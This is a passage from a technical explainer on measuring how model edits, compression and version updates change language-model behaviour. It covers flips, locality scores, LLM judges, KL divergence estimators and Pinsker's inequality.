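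De Cao and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the decision boundary. A classifier's probability can change a lot without crossing 0.50, so the predicted label stays the same. BART chooses its answer by *beam search*, which extends several promising partial answers at once and keeps the best. A small change in the probabilities can completely reorder these partial answers.

They also plotted BERT's raw scores before and after the corrections. Fine-tuning all layers had moved the scores of many claims whose labels stayed the same. The labels that flipped were mostly ones BERT had been unsure about. The retain accuracy of 87% therefore understates how much the classifier's behaviour changed, because most of the change did not affect its labels.

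### The same comparison with a different editing method

Mitchell and colleagues added a third task, continuing passages from Wikipedia. Their method, MEND, uses small extra networks to turn the gradient of a correction into a more selective weight change. They compared it with plain fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that also penalises KL divergence from the original model on unrelated inputs. In the table, success is the share of tests, including rephrasings, in which the corrected model gives the new output.

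| Task and model | Measure | Fine-tuning | With KL penalty | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, BERT | success | 0.76 | 0.64 | over 0.99 |
| | accuracy drawdown | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Question answering, BART | success | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | accuracy drawdown | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Wikipedia passages, distilGPT-2 | success | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
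| | perplexity drawdown | 0.938 | 0.059 | 0.225 |

Perplexity drawdown and accuracy drawdown are not comparable, so the Wikipedia task's much larger drawdown does not show that it suffered the most damage. Suppose a correction lowers the probability of every right token and every right label by 5%. A perplexity of 20 then rises to about 21.1, a drawdown of 1.1, because perplexity changes whenever the probability of the reference text does. A classifier that gave the right label a probability of 0.90 now gives it 0.855, but its drawdown is zero because accuracy changes only when a different label becomes the most probable.

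The corrections also differed in how much the model had to learn. In fact-checking it had to learn one of two labels, but in the Wikipedia task it had to learn a ten-token continuation, which matched what the original model would have written less than 1% of the time. A larger correction probably needs a larger weight change, which would also do more damage to the model's other behaviour.

Comparisons within the Wikipedia task are safer, because each uses the same model and measure. The KL penalty removed most of the damage to distilGPT-2, but the success rate dropped from 29% to 17%. On GPT-J, which is over 70 times larger, plain fine-tuning succeeded 80% of the time and raised perplexity by 0.125, while MEND succeeded 88% of the time and raised it by 0.031. So a more reliable correction to a generator doesn't have to do more damage to its other text.

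### Is writing text really the cause?

The 2021 results from De Cao and colleagues fit the decision-boundary argument, but they don't show that generating text caused the difference, because the BERT and BART experiments also differed in architecture, task data and kind of correction.

Their other methods also show much smaller differences between the tasks. KnowledgeEditor, which they trained to keep the model's outputs the same on other inputs, retained about 98% of them in both tasks. A version of it that limited only the distance between the weights retained fewer than half in both. Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change retained slightly more answers than labels, but only 81% of its corrections to answers succeeded, while all of its corrections to labels did.

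Mitchell and colleagues' results are even harder to explain by a simple contrast between labels and text. They used the same trained BERT and BART models as De Cao and colleagues, yet plain fine-tuning caused almost no drawdown on either. One likely reason is that they changed only some of the weights in the last few layers and used a step size ten times smaller. Some of BART's answers may have changed without affecting its accuracy, but that doesn't explain the difference, because De Cao and colleagues also measured accuracy and found that it fell by 4.50%. How a developer fine-tunes a model can therefore matter as much as whether the model returns a label or a short answer.

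Classifiers can also fail badly. *Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) tested over 20 methods for teaching language models new categories in stages, on four kinds of classification task. In one test, the models learned to recognise the intent behind a user's request, training on 15 sets of intents in turn without seeing the earlier sets again. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy across the intents learned so far fell from about 98% to about 10%.

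To find out what the models had lost, Zheng and colleagues froze each network and trained a new final layer on examples from all 15 sets. Accuracy with the new layer was high and hardly fell from the second stage onwards. The network still separated the old intents, but the original final layer no longer connected them to the right labels, because training on new labels had moved the vectors that layer stores for the old ones. Freezing the network after the first stage and also freezing the vectors for old labels worked about as well as more elaborate methods, or better.

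A high score on the intent task with a new final layer doesn't prove that much pretrained knowledge survived, because even networks with random weights did well after the same training. A harder task, identifying how two people or things in a sentence are related, provides better evidence. Pretraining clearly helped on that task, and the score with a new final layer again did not fall much.

These results limit the decision-boundary argument, because a label survives a small shift only if the boundary itself stays roughly where it was. A classifier can lose nearly all of its old behaviour at once if a correction adds labels or trains the final layer on only a few of the existing ones.

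### Flips in newer models

Studies of flips, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, cover larger and more recent models. Most of these studies examine compression or whole new versions of a model, so they test how sensitive different tasks are to a change, not how much damage a typical correction does.

Dutta and colleagues worked out why accuracy can stay level while many answers change. They measured the gap in probability between the two leading options on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were closer to switching to another option. After one kind of 4-bit compression, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

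Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At these rates, 30 of those right answers become wrong, and 53 of the 400 wrong ones change. Each question has four options, so about a third of the changed wrong answers, or 18, become right by chance. Accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 58.8%, although 83 answers have changed. The real fall is usually smaller, because changed wrong answers become right more often than chance predicts.

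They also counted flips on tasks with different kinds of output. The table gives results for 4-bit compression, but the range for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also includes 8-bit compression.

| Benchmark | What the model produces | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | a choice between given options | 3–6% |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | a choice between given options | 8–16% |
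| TriviaQA, general knowledge | a short written answer | 2–4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | a written solution in several steps | 12–30% |

TriviaQA has fewer flips than MMLU even though it requires written answers, which suggests that writing text is not enough to make a model fragile. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, because models are more confident in their answers to easy questions. They ran the two written tasks, TriviaQA and GSM8K, only on larger models, which tend to flip less, so the TriviaQA figure may be too low. The GSM8K figure is more striking because larger models should have had an advantage there too. GSM8K solutions are both hard and long, so near ties and repeated choices should cause the most changes there.

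Compression did some damage that appeared only when the models wrote freely. Llama 2 70B stayed within about one percentage point of its original accuracy on MMLU. But its score in short conversations, which GPT-4 graded on a ten-point scale, fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression method. Dutta and colleagues read the replies and found more mistakes and more ignored instructions. The grades are noisy. Two methods raised the 13-billion-weight model's score by about 0.3, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise, and some of the 70B model's falls were no larger. The 70B result is more convincing because all six methods lowered the score.

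*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion weights, to test whether the old model's confidence could predict which of its right answers the new version would get wrong. If the decision-boundary argument is right, confidence should predict these errors well on multiple-choice questions, where low confidence means the answer is close to the boundary.

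Sheng and Lu paired an answer that an update had broken with one that it had not, and checked how often the old model had been less confident in the broken one. On a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, this happened 74% to 84% of the time across five updates. On a small set of programming tasks, the range was 44% to 64%, not much better than guessing, though this result rests on only 10 to 17 broken answers per update. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the results differ because a multiple-choice answer depends on one choice, whereas an error in any part of a program can make it fail. Their measure of confidence for written answers is also an average over all the tokens, so a near tie between two candidates for one token out of 200 would hardly affect it.

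The way a task is scored can also make text look more fragile than it is. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports many losses in summarisation after model updates, but it counts even a slight drop in the number of words a summary shares with a reference summary as a loss. Replacing one word with a synonym can therefore count against the new model, whereas a multiple-choice answer counts against it only if the model picks a different option.

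Even a correct count of changed tokens doesn't show whether the text got worse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. On school mathematics problems, both changed the model's top choice at nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

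## Why is open-ended text hard to compare before and after a correction?

A language model that samples its tokens often gives different answers to the same prompt, even if nobody has changed the model. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model picks each one from eight equally likely options. Two answers match on any one token with probability 1/8, and on all ten with probability 1/8¹⁰, or about one in a billion. A developer who corrects this model and samples again will almost certainly find no exact matches with the old answers, whether or not the correction affected the model's behaviour on those prompts. The match rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate at which repeated samples from the original model match each other.

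### The original model as a baseline

For a single token, two samples from the original model match with probability Σp², where p is the original model's probability for each option. A sample from the original and one from the corrected model match with probability Σpq, where q is the corrected model's probability for the same option. These two rates can be equal even when the correction has changed the probabilities. If the original model splits its probability 50/50 between two tokens and the corrected model splits it 90/10, both rates are 0.5, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

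The corrected model, however, now agrees with itself 82% of the time. Putting all three rates together gives a measure that detects the change:

Σp² + Σq² − 2Σpq = Σ(p − q)²

This is zero only if both models give every token the same probability. Here it is 0.32.

For whole texts, all three rates are usually too close to zero to estimate, so a practical test has to count partial matches. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this to check whether an online service is running the model it advertises. As *DiFR* (2025) describes the method, it scores each pair of texts by how many characters or tokens agree, position by position. It then combines the scores within and between the two models, much as the formula above does. *DiFR* instead gives both models the same random numbers, which makes an unchanged model's output nearly repeatable.

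A developer can also compare meanings by using an *embedding model* to turn each text into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors indicates how alike the texts are, but these scores need a baseline too. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, so a score of 0.80 between a corrected model's metaphors and the original's would not indicate a change.

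The low end of the scale is also misleading. Answers to unrelated prompts scored about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, a level that *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had treated as a sign that models' answers were converging. These figures and the 0.805 come from different models and prompts, so the comparison is inexact. But they suggest that nearly all the differences a developer cares about fall within a narrow band near the top of the scale.

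### Greedy decoding tests one path

Greedy decoding should remove the random variation between runs, but rounding differences bring some of it back. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, ran Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, 1,000 times with greedy decoding on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two runs of the same model matched less than 8% of the time.

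All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They diverged because the number of requests the server processed together varied, which changed the order in which the hardware added numbers and therefore how it rounded them. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

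According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this kind of noise hardly affects tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. It can also affect benchmark scores. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points across different hardware and batch sizes, even with greedy decoding. A drop of a few points on such a test could therefore come entirely from rounding.

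Greedy decoding is repeatable, but it produces only one of the texts a model might write. Suppose a model gives "park" a probability of 0.21 and "beach" 0.20 after "On Sunday we went to the". If a correction makes the model write nonsense after "beach", the greedy output stays the same because it continues with "park", but about a fifth of sampled stories are ruined.

### Comparing answers with a reference

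Many locality tests avoid open-ended text by asking factual questions with short answers. Researchers still have to decide what to compare the corrected model's answers with. *LOKI* (2026) uses the original model's output. *MuEdit* (2026) uses reference answers from the dataset, which makes sense only if the original model gave those answers.

Reference answers often differ from what the model said before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard model-editing dataset. According to gpt-5-nano, only 33% of the reference answers agreed with Llama's answers. Even among those, the wording matched exactly just 0.5% of the time. On a version of CounterFact, the other standard dataset, the figures were higher, at 51% and 35.7%. Under exact matching, a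 model that answers "MIT" fails if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

The 33% depends on the judge's accuracy, unlike the exact-match score for ZsRE as a whole. But that score was only 0.2% before any correction, so a correction could ruin the model's knowledge and barely lower the score.

*Teacher-forced token accuracy* is more lenient. It is the share of the reference answer's tokens that the model ranks first when given the reference tokens before them. Many of these tokens are easy to predict from the preceding ones alone. For example, "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow "Massachusetts" whatever the question was. Llama scored 40.6% on the ZsRE questions where it agreed with the reference and 37.6% on the others. Because the score differs by only three points between facts the model has learned and facts it hasn't, it is a poor test of whether a correction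 has damaged the model's knowledge.

Teacher forcing also gives the model the length of the correct answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that editing methods which succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual procedure succeeded only 38.5% of the time when the models had to write and end their own answers. Much of the gap arose because the models had to decide where to stop. In one comparison on Llama 3, a fine-tuning method's success rate fell from 100% to 20.2% when Yang and colleagues stopped cutting the model's answers to the length of the reference answer. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating a name or adding something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

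Those figures measure the target behaviour, but the same problem affects scores for unrelated behaviour. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama 2 with the same fine-tuning method, locality was 42.0% under the usual procedure and 7.2% under the more realistic one.

### Choosing between two candidates

Another common measure checks only which of two answers the model gives a higher probability. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses a version of it. After an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, for example, the evaluator asks about other places in Paris and checks that "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome". If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.70 to 0.05 while that of "Rome" rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the model passes, even though it now gives an answer other than these two 91% of the time.

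*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) showed early on how much this test could miss. It introduced CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each test prompt. For example, one edit made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The ordinary test asks the model to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is", while CounterFact+ first states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The table shows how often GPT-J still preferred the right answer after a single edit.

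| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a cap on each weight's change | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also did worse on CounterFact+, because mentioning English by itself makes "English" a more likely answer. The edited models should therefore be compared with the unedited model in the first row. ROME scored 4 points below it on the old test and 30 points below it on the new one. MEMIT did best on the old test and fine-tuning did best on the new one, although fine-tuning is worse at carrying an edit over to rephrased questions.

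Long answers produce the same situation as a prompt that begins with the edited fact, so such prompts are less contrived than they may look. Once an answer has mentioned Darrieux, every later token depends on that mention.

### Word overlap and perplexity

Researchers have often compared longer texts by counting shared words. *BLEU*, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in an output also occur in a reference text. If the reference is "The drug is safe for children", then "The drug is not safe for children" shares six of its seven words and four of its six word pairs. "Children can take this medicine without risk" shares one word and no pairs. The score therefore favours the sentence with the opposite meaning. Interpreting the score also requires a baseline, because two samples from an unchanged model may have few words in common.

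Two related scores are still used in model editing. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) defines *fluency* as the entropy of the two- and three-word sequences in a text, and *consistency* as word overlap with a Wikipedia article, with more weight on rare words. The fluency score falls when a model repeats itself, a common fault after a bad edit, but it would be high for a text with its words shuffled at random.

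Perplexity on a fixed collection of texts involves no sampling and responds to small changes in probability, but it depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the collection. If the next word in a text is "park" and a correction moves all of the probability of "beach" to "morgue", perplexity doesn't change. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a serious but rare fault barely affects it. If a correction halves the probability of one token in every thousand, a perplexity of 20 rises to only about 20.01.

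### Do the scores respond to damage?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the older scores respond when an editing method disturbs a model more. They used MEMIT, which chooses a weight change Δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first part measures how far the edited facts, with keys kᵢ, are from their intended outputs mᵢ. The second measures how much the edit disturbs a sample of other facts, with keys kⱼ. The preservation setting λ sets the weight of the second part. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 at once and repeated this with values of λ from 150 to 1.5 million. The disturbance in the first edited layer was nearly 3,000 times as large at the lowest setting as at the highest.

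The older scores were compared with *top-1 agreement*, the share of unrelated prompts for which the edited and unedited models rank the same next token first.

| Dataset and score | Unedited | Highest λ | Usual λ | Lowest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: exact match | 21.3% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| CounterFact: right answer preferred of two | 89.3% | 89.7% | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| CounterFact: top-1 agreement | 100% | 95.4% | 76.8% | 74.1% |
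| ZsRE: exact match | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| ZsRE: teacher-forced token accuracy | 38.5% | 39.4% | 43.4% | 42.9% |
| ZsRE: top-1 agreement | 100% | 82.6% | 43.6% | 29.4% |

On CounterFact, the older scores changed by less than three points across the whole range, while top-1 agreement fell by more than 21 points. On ZsRE, both older scores rose after editing, even though the model's most likely first token had changed on most prompts.

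The older scores were more sensitive on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. The preference between two answers fell by 17 points on CounterFact, and teacher-forced accuracy on ZsRE varied by 23 points. As λ decreased, this accuracy rose from 38.6% to 46.5% and then fell to 23.9%. At one setting during the fall, it was 39.1%, almost the same as for the unedited model, even though top-1 agreement was only 5.6%.

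The choice of score can also change which method ranks higher. On ZsRE, AdaEdit had higher teacher-forced accuracy than MEMIT (48.0% against 43.3%) but lower top-1 agreement (13.8% against 46.0%).

Top-1 agreement has a serious limit, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It compares the two models' predictions only at the last token of the prompt, where each model predicts the first token of its answer. It therefore records no change when both answers begin with "Mike works at" and then name different employers, but it does record a change when one answer begins with "Mike" and the other with "He", even if they mean the same thing.

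The experiment also uses the disturbance inside the network as its standard, which favours measures of change over measures of quality. It shows that the older scores can miss large changes in a model's output, but not how many of those changes made the answers worse. Liu and colleagues also computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, but this too covers only the first token.

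### Passages instead of short answers

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) introduces LEME, a test in which edited models write whole passages. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model writes one text about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where it really stands. Raters judge on a seven-point scale whether the texts reflect the edit, stay true to other facts, avoid contradictions, keep to the topic and read naturally. Unedited models write about the same subjects as a control.

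The control matters because unedited models also make mistakes. An unedited Llama 2 with 7 billion weights averaged only 3.5 out of 7 for factual consistency when it wrote about the subjects of the edits. The average fell to 1.9 after editing with ROME and to 2.0 after editing with MEMIT, although both methods often did best on short-answer tests. Some passages changed far more than the edit required. After an edit changed the French writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, the model described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s. Another passage credited the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple.

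LEME's scores correlated only weakly with the short-answer scores. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.05 for factual and internal consistency, and only 0.10 to 0.17 even for whether the edit had worked. Rosati and colleagues also found that the earlier measures of fluency and word overlap generally matched human ratings poorly.

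Part of this lack of correlation may be noise. Human raters agreed only weakly about the passages (0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and unreliable ratings correlate poorly with any other measure. Agreement was higher, about 0.65, when annotators judged whether a passage supported or contradicted a particular statement. On this task, passages from the model edited with ROME supported fewer of the true statements than the unedited model's did. Some of those differences may be legitimate, since a tower in Rome should have different landmarks nearby.

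Rosati and colleagues first tried greedy decoding, but switched to sampling because greedy decoding gave much worse scores. A developer who had tested only the greedy text would therefore have rated the same edited models much lower.

### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of passages takes people too long, so researchers increasingly use another language model as a judge. Rosati and colleagues had GPT-4 rate passages, trained a smaller model on those ratings, and compared the smaller model's ratings with those of their human raters. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the reference answer and the edited model's answer, and asked whether the edited model's answer was correct. They report that this method agreed with human judgments better than exact matching did. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses their procedure to check whether edits succeed, but measures side effects with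 standard benchmarks.

A judge can accept "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and can notice an error that follows the right answer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this can matter by scoring the same versions of Llama 3 in three ways on unrelated questions from ZsRE.

| Version of Llama 3 | Teacher-forced accuracy | Exact match, own answers | Judge |
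|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38.2% | 16.2% | 44.4% |
| After AlphaEdit | 33.0% | 12.4% | 42.1% |
| After RLEdit | 49.2% | 14.2% | 41.0% |
| After UltraEdit | 46.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

RLEdit improved the model's answers to unrelated questions by 11 points when measured by teacher-forced accuracy, but made them slightly worse on the other two scores. The 3.4-point drop in the judge's score could be partly chance, since there were about 1,000 questions, but it does not support an improvement. Exact match is much higher here than in Liu and colleagues' test, presumably because the prompts were different.

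A judge that only marks answers right or wrong can miss changes in behaviour that don't affect correctness. In Liu and colleagues' tests, also on Llama 3 and ZsRE, the model edited with RLEdit had the same top-ranked first token as the unedited model on only 1.65% of unrelated prompts. The two teams applied the edits differently, so their results come from different edited models. Together, though, the results suggest that a model can begin nearly all its answers differently and still be right almost as often.

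To detect changes, a developer can show the judge one text from each model and ask whether the two texts convey the same information. Some pairs should come from the original model alone, because two of its stories about Sunday may also differ in content. If the judge labels 40% of those pairs different, a rate of 42% for pairs with one text from each model is weak evidence of a change.

Gu and colleagues warn that judges are sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and that answer length can bias them. The reference answers in editing datasets usually have fewer than five tokens, while the judged answers can run to 512. A bias that affects the original and corrected models equally partly cancels out when they are compared, so biases involving features that the correction changes are more harmful. For example, if a correction makes replies longer and the judge gives long replies higher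 scores, the scores will show an improvement that isn't there.

A judge may also tend to favour the first text it reads. If the original model's answer always comes first, this bias will make the correction look harmful, so the developer should have each pair judged in both orders. The judge's knowledge can also be out of date. If its training ended before July 2026 and it has no reference answer, it may mark "Andy Burnham" as an error and "Keir Starmer" as correct.

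## What does a divergence between the two models' probabilities show, and what does it miss?

Comparing texts takes repeated samples, a baseline and often a judge. A developer who can run both models can avoid much of this by comparing their probabilities directly, usually with KL divergence. The divergence covers every text the original model might write, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. But the calculation uses only probabilities, so it can't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a dangerous change of advice.

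### From one token to a whole text

For a classifier with two labels, the calculation takes one line. If the original model gives "spam" a probability of p and the corrected model gives it q, then

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A larger divergence doesn't always mean that the chosen output is more likely to change. When the spam filter's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.70, the divergence was 0.12 nats, but the label stayed the same. When "park" lost 0.01 of probability to "beach", the divergence was only 0.0005 nats, but the greedy output changed.

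For text, the *chain rule* splits the divergence into one part per token:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ)]

P and Q are the original and corrected models' distributions over whole texts. Pₜ and Qₜ are their next-token distributions at position t, given the same opening, and E is the average over openings sampled from P.

Suppose the original model continues a story with "park" 80% of the time and "beach" 20% of the time. A correction doesn't change these probabilities or those of the token after "park", but after "beach" it changes a 50/50 choice between two tokens to 90/10. The divergence at that choice is 0.51 nats. The original model reaches it in 20% of its texts, so the divergence for the whole text is 0.2 × 0.51, or about 0.10 nats.

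A real vocabulary allows far too many openings to list, so Mitchell and colleagues calculated the divergence differently for each of their three tasks. For fact-checking, they used the exact formula for two labels. For question answering, they compared the two models' next-token distributions at each token of the reference answer, such as "EastEnders" for the question "To which fictional work does Dennis Rickman belong in?", and averaged the results. For Wikipedia passages, they did the same at every token of the passage.

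These averages are approximations, because the models might not have written the reference text themselves. If the original model would have answered "Coronation Street" instead of "EastEnders", only the comparison at the first token covers a prediction it would make when writing its own answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from the model would be more principled. They argue that the reference texts are close enough, since they come from the datasets the models were trained on, and that using them takes less computation.

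### Estimating the divergence from samples

The plain *Monte Carlo* method samples many texts from the original model, calculates ln(P/Q) for each and takes the average. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares it with two alternatives. John Schulman proposed the first in 2020. It adds Q/P − 1 to each result, a term that averages zero over many samples and ensures that no result is negative. The second is the paper's own *Rao-Blackwellized* estimator. It also samples texts from the original model, but at each position it calculates the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary. This requires no extra runs of the models, because they already compute all those probabilities.

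The table shows what each method returns for one sampled token when a 50/50 choice becomes 90/10.

| Method | Sampled token rose to 90% | Sampled token fell to 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| Schulman's estimator | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Exact at each position | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

All three are right on average, but the plain method can return a negative estimate even though the divergence is never negative. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate also varies for longer texts, because it depends on which openings are sampled, but Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than the plain method's. When they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, the Rao-Blackwellized method gave the most stable estimates.

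Schulman's estimator has no such guarantee, and its variance can be unlimited. Suppose a correction raises a token's probability from one in a million to 10%, and every other token loses a tenth of its probability. The true divergence is 0.105 nats. A thousand samples from the original model will almost certainly not include the new token, and Schulman's estimator will return 0.005, about a twentieth of the true value. If the token appears once, the estimate jumps to about 100. The plain method returns 0.105 in nearly every case. Schulman's estimator can therefore mislead a developer looking for new, unwanted behaviour, even though it does better in the table.

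An estimator that works for measurement can also fail in training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding the plain estimate directly to the loss produces a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that using Schulman's estimator in the loss produces, on average, the gradient of the divergence with P and Q swapped.

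### Which model comes first

Swapping P and Q changes what the divergence measures. *Forward KL* means KL(original ‖ corrected), which Mitchell and colleagues use for locality, and *reverse KL* means KL(corrected ‖ original). The table shows both when the probability of one continuation changes a lot and the others keep their relative probabilities.

| Change in the continuation's probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
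|---|---|---|
| From 10% to one in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| From one in a million to 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 |

Forward KL is high when the corrected model has almost stopped writing something the original wrote often, so a developer who worries about lost abilities has more reason to use it. A developer who worries about new faults has more reason to use reverse KL, which is high when the corrected model often writes something the original almost never wrote.

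Forward KL uses texts from the original model, so a developer can generate them once and reuse them for every attempted correction. Reverse KL takes more computation because each corrected model has to generate new texts. But those texts can reveal faults, such as endless repetition, that occur only after an opening the original model would almost never write.

### What a small divergence guarantees

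*Pinsker's inequality* turns a divergence into a promise about behaviour. Take any yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it contains an insult. The share of texts for which the answer is yes can differ between the two models by at most

√(KL/2)

This holds for every such question, including ones nobody has thought to ask, and for either direction of KL. The divergence must be measured over whole texts, so a per-token figure must first be multiplied by the number of tokens in the text.

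| KL per text | KL per token, for 200 tokens | Largest possible change in any behaviour's frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 50 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 percentage points |

A guarantee of one percentage point thus requires a divergence of at most a millionth of a nat per token. If every token were a choice between two equally likely options, a correction could move each probability by at most about 0.07 percentage points, such as from 50% to 50.07%. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per token, the inequality provides no guarantee.

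Guarantees about smaller parts of a text are easier to obtain. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) combines Pinsker's inequality with the chain rule to cover tests that look at only k of a text's n tokens, given the text before them. Averaged over positions, the frequency of a positive result can change by at most √(k·KL/2n). For a test of one token in a 200-token text, keeping this change within one percentage point allows a KL of 0.04 nats per text, 200 times as much as the same guarantee for the whole text. But the one-token guarantee only limits the average change in how often the next word is an insult. A small increase at every position could still add up to a large increase in the share of texts that contain an insult.

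Such a small divergence is also hard to measure. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives an approximation for models that are close to each other, in which the variance of ln(P/Q) across texts is about twice the KL divergence. At a divergence of 0.0002 nats, the standard deviation is then 0.02, a hundred times the average that plain Monte Carlo estimates. That method would need about a million texts to reach a standard error of 10% of the divergence.

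The same approximation lets the developer estimate the divergence with less work, by measuring the variance of ln(P/Q) and halving it. If the values of ln(P/Q) follow a bell curve, about 200 texts are enough for a standard error of 10%. A correction that makes rare but large changes would not produce a bell curve, and a sample of 200 texts could miss those changes entirely. Rounding errors can also easily exceed the difference that the developer wants to measure, because the 16-bit format bfloat16 can store a token's raw score near 20 only to the nearest 0.125.

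Pinsker's inequality gives an upper limit on how much the model's behaviour can change, and the actual change is often much smaller. A high divergence means the guarantee is weak, but it doesn't show that any behaviour people care about has changed.

### Synonyms and harmful advice

Suppose a model chooses equally often between "begin" and "start", and a correction makes it choose "begin" 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.51 nats, but readers would probably never notice the change. Suppose another correction raises the probability of a dangerous dose in a medical answer from 1% to 5%. The divergence is only 0.025 nats, although five times as many people get the dangerous answer. A limit on KL divergence strict enough to prevent the second change would also rule out many harmless ones.

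The second divergence would still be 0.025 nats if the dose were the right one and the original model usually gave a wrong one.

A developer can partly solve this by grouping texts with the same meaning and adding up their probabilities before calculating the divergence. "Begin" and "start" then count as one option, so the change between them contributes nothing, while the change in the dose still contributes 0.025 nats. Grouping can lower a divergence but never raise it. However, it requires a judge to decide which texts mean the same, and comparing probabilities was supposed to avoid the need for one.

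### Rare changes in a long average

Developers often report KL, like perplexity, as an average per token, which can hide a serious change at one token. If the dose is one token in a 200-token answer and nothing else changes, its 0.025 nats average out to about 0.0001 nats per token. A correction that shifts a choice between synonyms from 50/50 to 52/48 at every token averages 0.0008 nats, more than six times as much.

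Averaging over prompts has the same effect. Suppose a correction causes a divergence of 5 nats per answer on one prompt in a thousand, and none on the rest. The average is 0.005 nats per answer. By Pinsker's inequality, no behaviour's overall frequency can have changed by more than five percentage points, but its frequency on the affected prompts may have changed much more. The developer could reveal the problem by reporting the highest divergences in the sample along with the average.

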